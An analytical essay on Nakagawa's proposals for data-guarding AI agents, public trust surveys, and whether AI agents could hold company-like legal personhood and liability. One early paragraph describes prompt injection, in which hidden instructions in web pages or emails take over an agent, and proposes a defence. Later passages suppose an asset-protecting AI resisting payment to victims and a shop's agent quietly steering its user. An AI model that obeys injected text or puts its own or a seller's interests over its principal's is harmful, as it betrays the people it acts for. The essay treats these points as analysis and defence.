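Agents in use in 2026 have removed much of the difficulty Nakagawa saw in earlier systems. Users can state their wishes in ordinary language, and the agent can compare those wishes with a shop's terms. Many agents also ask before taking a sensitive step and let the user give standing approval for steps of that kind, which is a simple version of his learning rule.

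Today's agents differ from Nakagawa's mainly in purpose. Companies build them chiefly to finish tasks, and sharing more data often makes a task easier. They do not usually keep a list where the person can check the purpose, time limit and rule on onward transfer for each kind of data. Nakagawa leaves open who would run his agent. It could run on the person's phone, but he also allows for a social media company to provide it, and that company would then be guarding data it wants for itself.

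Takeover has become easier in a way he did not discuss in 2022. An agent that reads web pages and emails may follow instructions an attacker has hidden in them, so the attacker needs neither a password nor malware. This strengthens the case for a separate list of conditions. If an ordinary program enforces the list, it can refuse to release medical records regardless of what the language model has just read.

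### What the surveys found

In 2021, Nakagawa surveyed 501 members of the public and 23 experts, including medical, legal and AI researchers, about a Covid contact-tracing app, a medical chat app and a talking care robot. He included only members of the public who had heard of such systems. Of the 501, 406 wanted to decide who uses their health data and for what purpose, which suggests a demand for something like his agent.

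The answers on trust are harder to interpret. Of the 501 respondents, 350 said they would trust the chat app's advice, but 327 said it could cause harm by giving wrong information, so at least 176 people said both. That fits Nakagawa's idea of trust without understanding. People's trust also did not match the technical facts. The contact-tracing app could not track where its users went, yet 129 of the 198 members of the public who called privacy very important had not installed it. Six of the seven experts who called privacy very important had installed it, though Nakagawa warns that the expert group is too small for firm conclusions.

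The second survey, in summer 2022, had 4,868 respondents and covered six uses of AI. The specialists were doctors and nurses for the medical uses, people with legal training or legal jobs for the courts, and government employees for policy. The table shows how many trusted each system and how many thought the person in charge should use its output directly.

| Use of AI | Trust, public | Trust, specialists | Direct use, public | Direct use, specialists |
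|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | 20.7% | 16.0% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Diagnosis and surgery support | 15.8% | 17.1% | 14.1% | 12.7% |
| Triage | 16.2% | 18.2% | 11.6% | 8.5% |
| Policy support | 15.3% | 21.6% | 13.7% | 11.2% |
| Court support | 14.0% | 20.1% | 5.7% | 10.4% |
| Predicting reoffending | 12.6% | 16.9% | 5.2% | 9.9% |

Public trust in medical chat was 70% in the first survey and 21% in the second. The wording probably explains much of the gap. The first survey asked people whether or not they would trust the advice, while the second offered one answer for trust and four for different reasons to distrust. Neither figure reliably measures how much the public trusts AI, and both predate ChatGPT. They also cannot support Nakagawa's later claim that people trust AI output about as much as human output, because the respondents did not rate human doctors or judges for comparison.

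Nakagawa concludes that about 80% of people accept these systems, at least with conditions, and that better science education could bring the public closer to the specialists. But doctors and nurses trusted medical chat less than the public did, which counts against the claim about education.

The surveys give little support to agents that act as well as advise. Excluding medical chat, where the question had an extra option, 73% to 77% of the public and 78% to 86% of specialists wanted the person in charge to treat the output as a reference and make the decision. However, all of these systems help a professional decide about somebody else, often with a life or a prison sentence at stake. People may be more relaxed about an agent that shops for them.

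Nakagawa surveyed 2,749 people about avatars that outlive the people they represent. Only 3.7% would let their avatar go on talking to visitors, or 5.4% if they were paid while alive. The figures were 9.1% and 12.2% for an avatar that visitors could only look at. The survey asked about public avatars, though, and people might be more open to a private agent that finds a lost bank account for their family.

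## Whether an AI can bear responsibility

An agent that only guards data can do limited damage, but one that buys things and signs contracts can lose its principal a lot of money. People cannot sue a program over a bad deal, as they could a human agent. Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, report that AI counts as an object in every jurisdiction that has ruled on the question.

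To change this, the law would have to give AI legal personhood. The law recognises humans as persons because of what they are, whereas it creates companies as a convenient way to arrange who owes what to whom. Nakagawa is interested in the kind of personhood companies have.

### From open question to preference

In 2020, Nakagawa mostly reported the debate. Nearly all the guidelines he compared treated AI as a tool or ignored its legal status. The exception was the IEEE, which in version 2 of its document called human-like status premature and suggested looking first at the partial rights of animals, employees and companies. It had gone further in the first edition. There it argued that if AI has no legal status, somebody has to trace responsibility back through everyone who built the tools, built the system and ran it, and the answer varies with the country and the case. It argued that a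 status like a company's would make the law clearer and leave fewer victims without redress.

Nakagawa himself suggested that if self-driving cars made road accidents as rare as rail or air accidents, society should put finding the cause of each accident before holding somebody legally responsible. He added that AI might act autonomously sooner than people expected, so society might soon need to decide its status.

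Railways and airlines are a good model for investigating accidents, but they have not done away with blame. Airlines still compensate victims, and executives of the railway company JR West were tried and acquitted over the 2005 Amagasaki derailment, which killed 107 people. According to Hiroki Okamoto (岡本), in *AI への法人格付与に関する私法上の覚書（2・完）*, the Japanese government also intended to keep liability for self-driving cars with whoever controls and benefits from their operation, and to help insurers recover the money from manufacturers. Victims could then be sure of payment even if the investigation took a long time.

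In March 2021 slides for the Cabinet Office's council on its social principles, Nakagawa concluded that the realistic course was to shelve the debate on human-like personhood and give AI agents some form of personhood like a company's. Two months later, he found limits in the theories he had been reviewing and proposed a status for partly autonomous agents, drawing on the legal theorist Gunther Teubner. In Teubner's approach, an AI counts as an actor because of its dealings with others, regardless of what goes on inside it.

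Nakagawa was more guarded in *AI agentの法的位置づけについての考察* (February 2024). He says that company-like personhood would make the legal effect of an agent's acts clear, but leaves open whether an agent can or should have it. That September, he wrote that AI was still far from equal to a natural person, but that it was becoming realistic to say it could do legal work that companies do, such as making contracts.

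The subject reached a wider public in June 2025, when Nikkei interviewed Nakagawa on whether AI can have legal personality. RIKEN (2025) summed up the difficulty as setting rules for responsibility while AI spreads through marketing, recruitment and services. His research note and book chapter on the question followed in December. Nakagawa (2025) clearly favours personhood on his poster for fiscal 2025, which ended in March 2026. He writes that people would gain a great deal of time and freedom if they could live alongside AI agents they strongly trusted and that had legal personhood.

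### The arguments he reviews

The oldest is by the American law professor Lawrence Solum, who asked in 1992 whether an AI could serve as a trustee and manage property for somebody else. In the 2021 slides, Nakagawa retells this in three stages. The AI helps a human trustee with many simple trusts, then invests so well that the human has to follow its advice, and finally does everything itself. One objection is that an AI could not compensate anyone if it broke its duties. Solum answers that it could take out insurance. Insurers do not cover deliberate wrongdoing, but designers could build the AI to avoid it. The last step is the weakest because nobody can yet guarantee such a design.

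Solum also considers the objection that "something is missing" from AI, such as a soul, consciousness, intentions, feelings or free will. On his posters, Nakagawa says Solum replied that if an AI behaves as though it had these things, nobody has concrete grounds to deny that it has them, so the objection fails. This overstates Solum's claim. In his article, Solum wanted both good behaviour and evidence from cognitive science that the processes behind it resemble those of a human mind. Nakagawa included this condition in the 2021 slides but not on the posters. The condition matters less for Nakagawa's own proposal, since companies have no soul or feelings either.

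In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White seek a way to attribute knowledge to an AI agent and then to its principal. Suppose an agent buys a used car for someone after reading, deep in the listing, that the car was once in a flood. A buyer who knew of a defect usually cannot complain about it later, so it matters whether the agent's knowledge counts as hers. If the AI is merely her tool, it automatically does, but Nakagawa (2024) reports that AI's complexity makes this assumption doubtful. Treating the knowledge as hers is still fairer here, because the seller disclosed the damage and the buyer chose to let software read for her.

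Chopra and White think personhood for AI is a practical decision for society rather than a fact to be discovered. Nakagawa calls their book a classic and attributes to them the point that AI should not be denied all legal standing just to avoid the discussion. He clearly sympathises with them.

Nakagawa presents Brandeis Marshall (2023) as the firmest opponent. She argues that nobody has assessed AI's effects, that people do not recognise its bias and unfairness, and that no guardrails make it obey the law. Until this changes, she thinks society should keep AI to one side and not be rushed by the tech industry's love of speed. Nakagawa does not reply to her argument, but one could say that her reasons support a delay more than a permanent refusal, and that a fund for victims might be useful precisely because AI is unreliable. She could rightly answer that such a fund would not make the AI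 safer.

Claudio Novelli, Luciano Floridi and Giovanni Sartor (2024) distinguish two theories of personhood. Nakagawa writes that under the "singularist" theory, an entity with one relevant capacity can hold the matching right or duty, so an AI could be a legal person for share trading alone. Under the "cluster" theory, personhood is a bundle of statuses, such as being able to own property and make contracts. He infers that an AI would then need all or much of the bundle that a human has. This does not follow, because a company can own property and make contracts but cannot vote or marry. The corporate AI that Nakagawa himself describes would need a small bundle of this kind, since it would have to own money, owe compensation and answer claims in court.

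Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal philosopher, rejects full personhood for robots and proposes testing new forms of liability in open settings, building on the special deregulated zones that Japan has had since 2003. He would use the results to decide how far an AI's liability should go. Self-driving cars are one example, because many parties share responsibility for them. Nakagawa again only reports the proposal, but a trial could help test his own by showing how often agents lose money, how much they lose and whether their funds are large enough.

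### What agency law requires

Nakagawa uses the American *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a scholarly summary of court-made rules, to work out what an AI agent could legally do, because he finds the Restatement well organised. Under these rules an agent must be a legal person, and the drafters class a computer program as an instrument of its user. Nakagawa cites Powell (2020), who says that direct personhood for AI would require a fundamental change to the Restatement's definition of a person. He also cites Kolt (2024), who doubts that it is appropriate to give legal authority to agents whose behaviour people cannot predict well or see much of.

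An agent in this sense is a fiduciary, which means that it must put its principal's interests before its own. Nakagawa argues that only a legal person with property can be a fiduciary. A tool AI therefore cannot be one, but a corporate AI can.

Nakagawa is right that only a legal person can owe a duty, but the duty does not depend on that person having assets. A penniless nephew who sells his aunt's car for her owes her complete loyalty. His lack of money matters only if he cheats her and she tries to recover her loss. Assets therefore make the duty worth enforcing, but Nakagawa treats them as a condition for its existence.

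They also protect poorly against disloyalty that nobody notices. A large online shop's agent might steer its user towards the shop's own products, each slightly more expensive than the alternative, and she would never notice the loss, let alone claim for it. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that computer scientists have done too little work on loyalty and on the third parties an agent deals with, although both are central to agency law.

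Nakagawa is more convincing on authority. An agent must recognise when it is about to exceed its authority and check with its principal. The more detail the principal gives at the start, the less often the agent has to ask, but giving detail takes time, and constant questions defeat the purpose of having an agent. He regards finding the right balance as a problem of interface design. But an agent that confidently misreads an instruction will not realise it ought to ask. Fixed limits on price and quantity would catch many such errors. In *The historical background of the legal positioning of AI agents*, Nakagawa (2025) goes through the acts an agent performs under the Restatement and asks which a tool AI could carry out by strictly following orders, and which an autonomous AI could.

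### One bad purchase, three arrangements

The fiscal 2025 poster sets out three arrangements for AI agents:

- **Tool AI:** The user controls the agent completely and gives it detailed orders, so she is responsible for what it does. On the previous year's poster, Nakagawa adds that the provider may be liable in some cases.
- **Insured tool:** The agent acts autonomously, and the user insures its acts. She pays the premium and chooses the policy, including the deductible, the part of a loss she bears herself.
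- **Corporate AI:** The agent has assets and at least partial legal personhood, and pays for losses from those assets. It may also take out insurance of its own.

Suppose the owner of a guesthouse tells her agent to order 20 more of her dining chairs. The chairs cost ¥15,000 each (all sums here are invented), so she expects to pay ¥300,000. But the workshop sells them in crates of ten, and the agent orders 20 crates. The bill is ¥3 million for 200 chairs, which the workshop makes to order and will not take back.

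The 180 surplus chairs cost ¥2.7 million. If she can resell them for ¥5,000 each, she recovers ¥900,000 and loses ¥1.8 million. If they carry the guesthouse's name and nobody wants them, she loses the full ¥2.7 million. In this example, the insurance has a deductible of ¥100,000 and a high limit, and the corporate AI has assets of ¥2 million and no insurance.

| Arrangement | Loss of ¥1.8 million | Loss of ¥2.7 million |
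|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Owner bears ¥1.8 million | Owner bears ¥2.7 million |
| Insured tool | Owner bears ¥100,000, insurer ¥1.7 million | Owner bears ¥100,000, insurer ¥2.6 million |
| Corporate AI | AI pays ¥1.8 million | AI pays ¥2 million, ¥700,000 is left over |

With an insured tool, the owner gets this result only if the insurer accepts the claim. The insurer might argue that "20 more" was a careless instruction, and she might argue that any competent agent would have understood it. Nakagawa admits that such disputes are hard to settle and also arise when a corporate AI has insurance. He expects a corporate AI to pay its principal faster. That seems right for clear cases, but somebody still has to decide whether the AI made the mistake, and if the AI decides, it has a reason to blame the instruction.

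Nakagawa makes the corporate AI fully responsible, but only up to its assets, and does not say who bears the remaining ¥700,000. That depends on whose contract it is. If the AI bought the chairs in the owner's name, she still owes the workshop the full price and bears the shortfall. If the AI bought them in its own name, to pass 20 of them on to her, the workshop bears the shortfall because its customer is bankrupt.

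Nakagawa's partial answer is that larger assets would give an AI more credit and let people trust it with more. A careful workshop would not accept a ¥3 million order on credit from an AI with ¥2 million in assets, but it would also have to know what else the AI owes. If the same agent serves a thousand guesthouses and misreads crates for all of them, its assets will cover very little of the total it owes.

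### Who provides the money

Nakagawa also leaves open where the assets come from. If the guesthouse owner provides them, she is paying for her own losses in advance. If the maker does, the fund works like a guarantee and the product's price will reflect it. If investors do, they would want a return, so the AI would have to charge fees, much like an ordinary company that runs on software. People provide the money in each case, and compared with insurance, corporate AI mainly adds a cap on what victims can recover.

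Even the cap on liability may not require legal personhood. In Roman law, a master could set aside assets, called a peculium, for a slave to trade with. The slave was not a legal person, and people who traded with the slave could generally recover from the master up to the value of the fund. 四方 (2023), in *AI（人工知能）の私法上の法的性質についての一考察*, discusses the peculium alongside approaches that give AI no legal status. A modern version would let a user or maker set aside a fixed sum for an AI agent that the law still treated as an object.

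The cap could also protect makers who don't deserve it. In the 2021 slides, Nakagawa adapts a table based on Pagallo in which claims might no longer reach the owner or operator of a partly autonomous AI once the AI has insurance and property. The maker might still be liable, but finding the cause to prevent another accident would come first. On the fiscal 2024 poster, he lists the provider as possibly liable for a tool AI, but only the AI itself for a corporate AI. Makers would therefore be safest from claims when their products are most autonomous.

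Okamoto notes that under current Japanese law, founders can already set up a non-profit foundation around an AI with only ¥3 million of property. The property need not be cash, so they could presumably contribute the AI software itself. The foundation would then be a legal person with no money to pay a victim. Okamoto expects courts to use their existing powers against abuse, such as looking behind a company to the people who control it. Those powers would reach a maker who deliberately empties the foundation's funds, but not one who honestly underestimates the risk. The law would also need to require assets or insurance in proportion to the harm the AI could do, and to keep the maker liable for defects.

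### The case for leaving the law alone

Okamoto, who teaches private law at the University of Tsukuba, sees no need for AI personhood at present. He argues that the law came to treat all humans as full persons because of a philosophical belief in individual dignity and because individuals had begun to trade for themselves. Neither reason applies to AI, which can beat people at chess-like games but has no purpose of its own in winning. He illustrates the second reason with two children's stories by Niimi Nankichi. In one, a fox and a man come to understand each other. In the other, a fox takes coins to a shop and buys gloves. Okamoto writes that only the second fox would qualify in private law, because it makes a purchase.

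AI agents now buy things too, so his second reason is weaker than it was in 2020, though they still spend other people's money for other people's purposes. A company-like AI would not need purposes of its own, since its founders would set them. Okamoto accepts that such a body could work if the law kept its assets separate from the founders'. But he doubts many people would want one when an ordinary company can already use AI to make decisions, and he thinks people would feel safer with an AI that belongs to a reputable firm.

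Nakagawa can answer the first doubt because an agent with its own assets would relieve its user of losses, unlike an ordinary company's internal software. He answers the second by saying that a well-funded AI would earn trust. But Okamoto's point fits better with Nakagawa's own view that ordinary users judge an operator by its record.

The Japanese government has chosen to work with existing law. The economy ministry (METI)'s *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (April 2026) explains how courts might apply existing rules when AI harms a third party. It creates no new rules, and the courts make the final decision. It deals mainly with negligence under Article 709 of the Civil Code and with product liability.

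*METI Publishes “Guidelines on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability”* (Shirane and Yasuda, 2026) explains how the ministry distinguishes AI that supports a human decision from AI that replaces one. A user of supportive AI must take as much care as someone working without it. AI counts as a replacement only if there is a real need to hand over the decision, for instance because of the volume of work, and if the system is accurate and safe enough. A user of replacement AI need not check every output but must set up a sound process, monitor it and reduce the risks. Developers must design the system carefully and explain its limits, and they are held to a higher standard when the AI replaces human judgement.

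In one of the ministry's invented cases, an inspection firm uses AI to screen X-ray images of bags and sends the uncertain ones to human reviewers. The system very rarely misses anything, but it misses a knife blade left in a bag, and a consumer cuts herself. The firm was probably not negligent if it built and ran its process properly, and the AI's developer is unlikely to be liable if the AI was as accurate as a human inspector and met the contract. The victim could still seek compensation from the bag's maker, since a bag with a blade in it is defective. But somebody harmed by a purely digital service might have no such defendant, because Japan's product liability law covers only physical goods. This gap is the best argument for a fund like Nakagawa's, which could pay even when nobody was at fault.

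The guidance is less helpful for AI agents, which METI covers only in a supplementary discussion. Shirane and Yasuda report that an agent may fit either category, and they expect advanced agents that pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions to need case-by-case treatment. PwC (2026) still advises businesses considering agents to know the guidance, because it suggests measures that reduce their risk of liability. The guidance would not settle the dispute over the chairs, since METI leaves the user's own losses mainly to her contract with the provider.

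### Compensation and blame

In *AI倫理*, Toru Nishigaki and Shigeo Kawashima argue that only a being with free will can be morally responsible, and that a being whose actions others can fully predict has no free will. A programmed machine is predictable in principle, so in their view it cannot be responsible. In *AIと倫理*, Sakurai (2020) uses their argument to conclude that AI is a tool, and that victims can hold its makers and users responsible but not the AI itself.

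The part about prediction is weaker, because Nishigaki and Kawashima themselves write that even designers find it hard to predict a program that learns. They could correctly reply that unpredictability is necessary but not sufficient for free will, but then something else must explain why AI lacks free will.

In his slides, Nakagawa reports Chopra and White's opposing view that a human act is free if the person's own reasoning caused it, and that an AI can act freely in the same sense. Rather than rest his proposal on this view, he sets aside human-like personhood and treats law as a way to regulate outward relations. That is enough for compensation, because a company can owe money even though it has no conscience.

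It does not make the AI morally responsible, and Solum's comparison with companies helps less than Nakagawa's summary suggests. Solum points out that criminal law punishes companies although they feel no pain. But a fine on a company takes money from its shareholders, and its managers may lose their jobs, so they have a reason to behave better. A corporate AI might have no shareholders or managers. A fine would then deter it only if its designers had made it protect its assets, and an AI that protects its assets may also resist paying victims. Nakagawa's case of the autonomous drone has a similar problem, because a fund could compensate the family of a dead civilian, but the payment would not make the fund responsible for the decision to send the drone.
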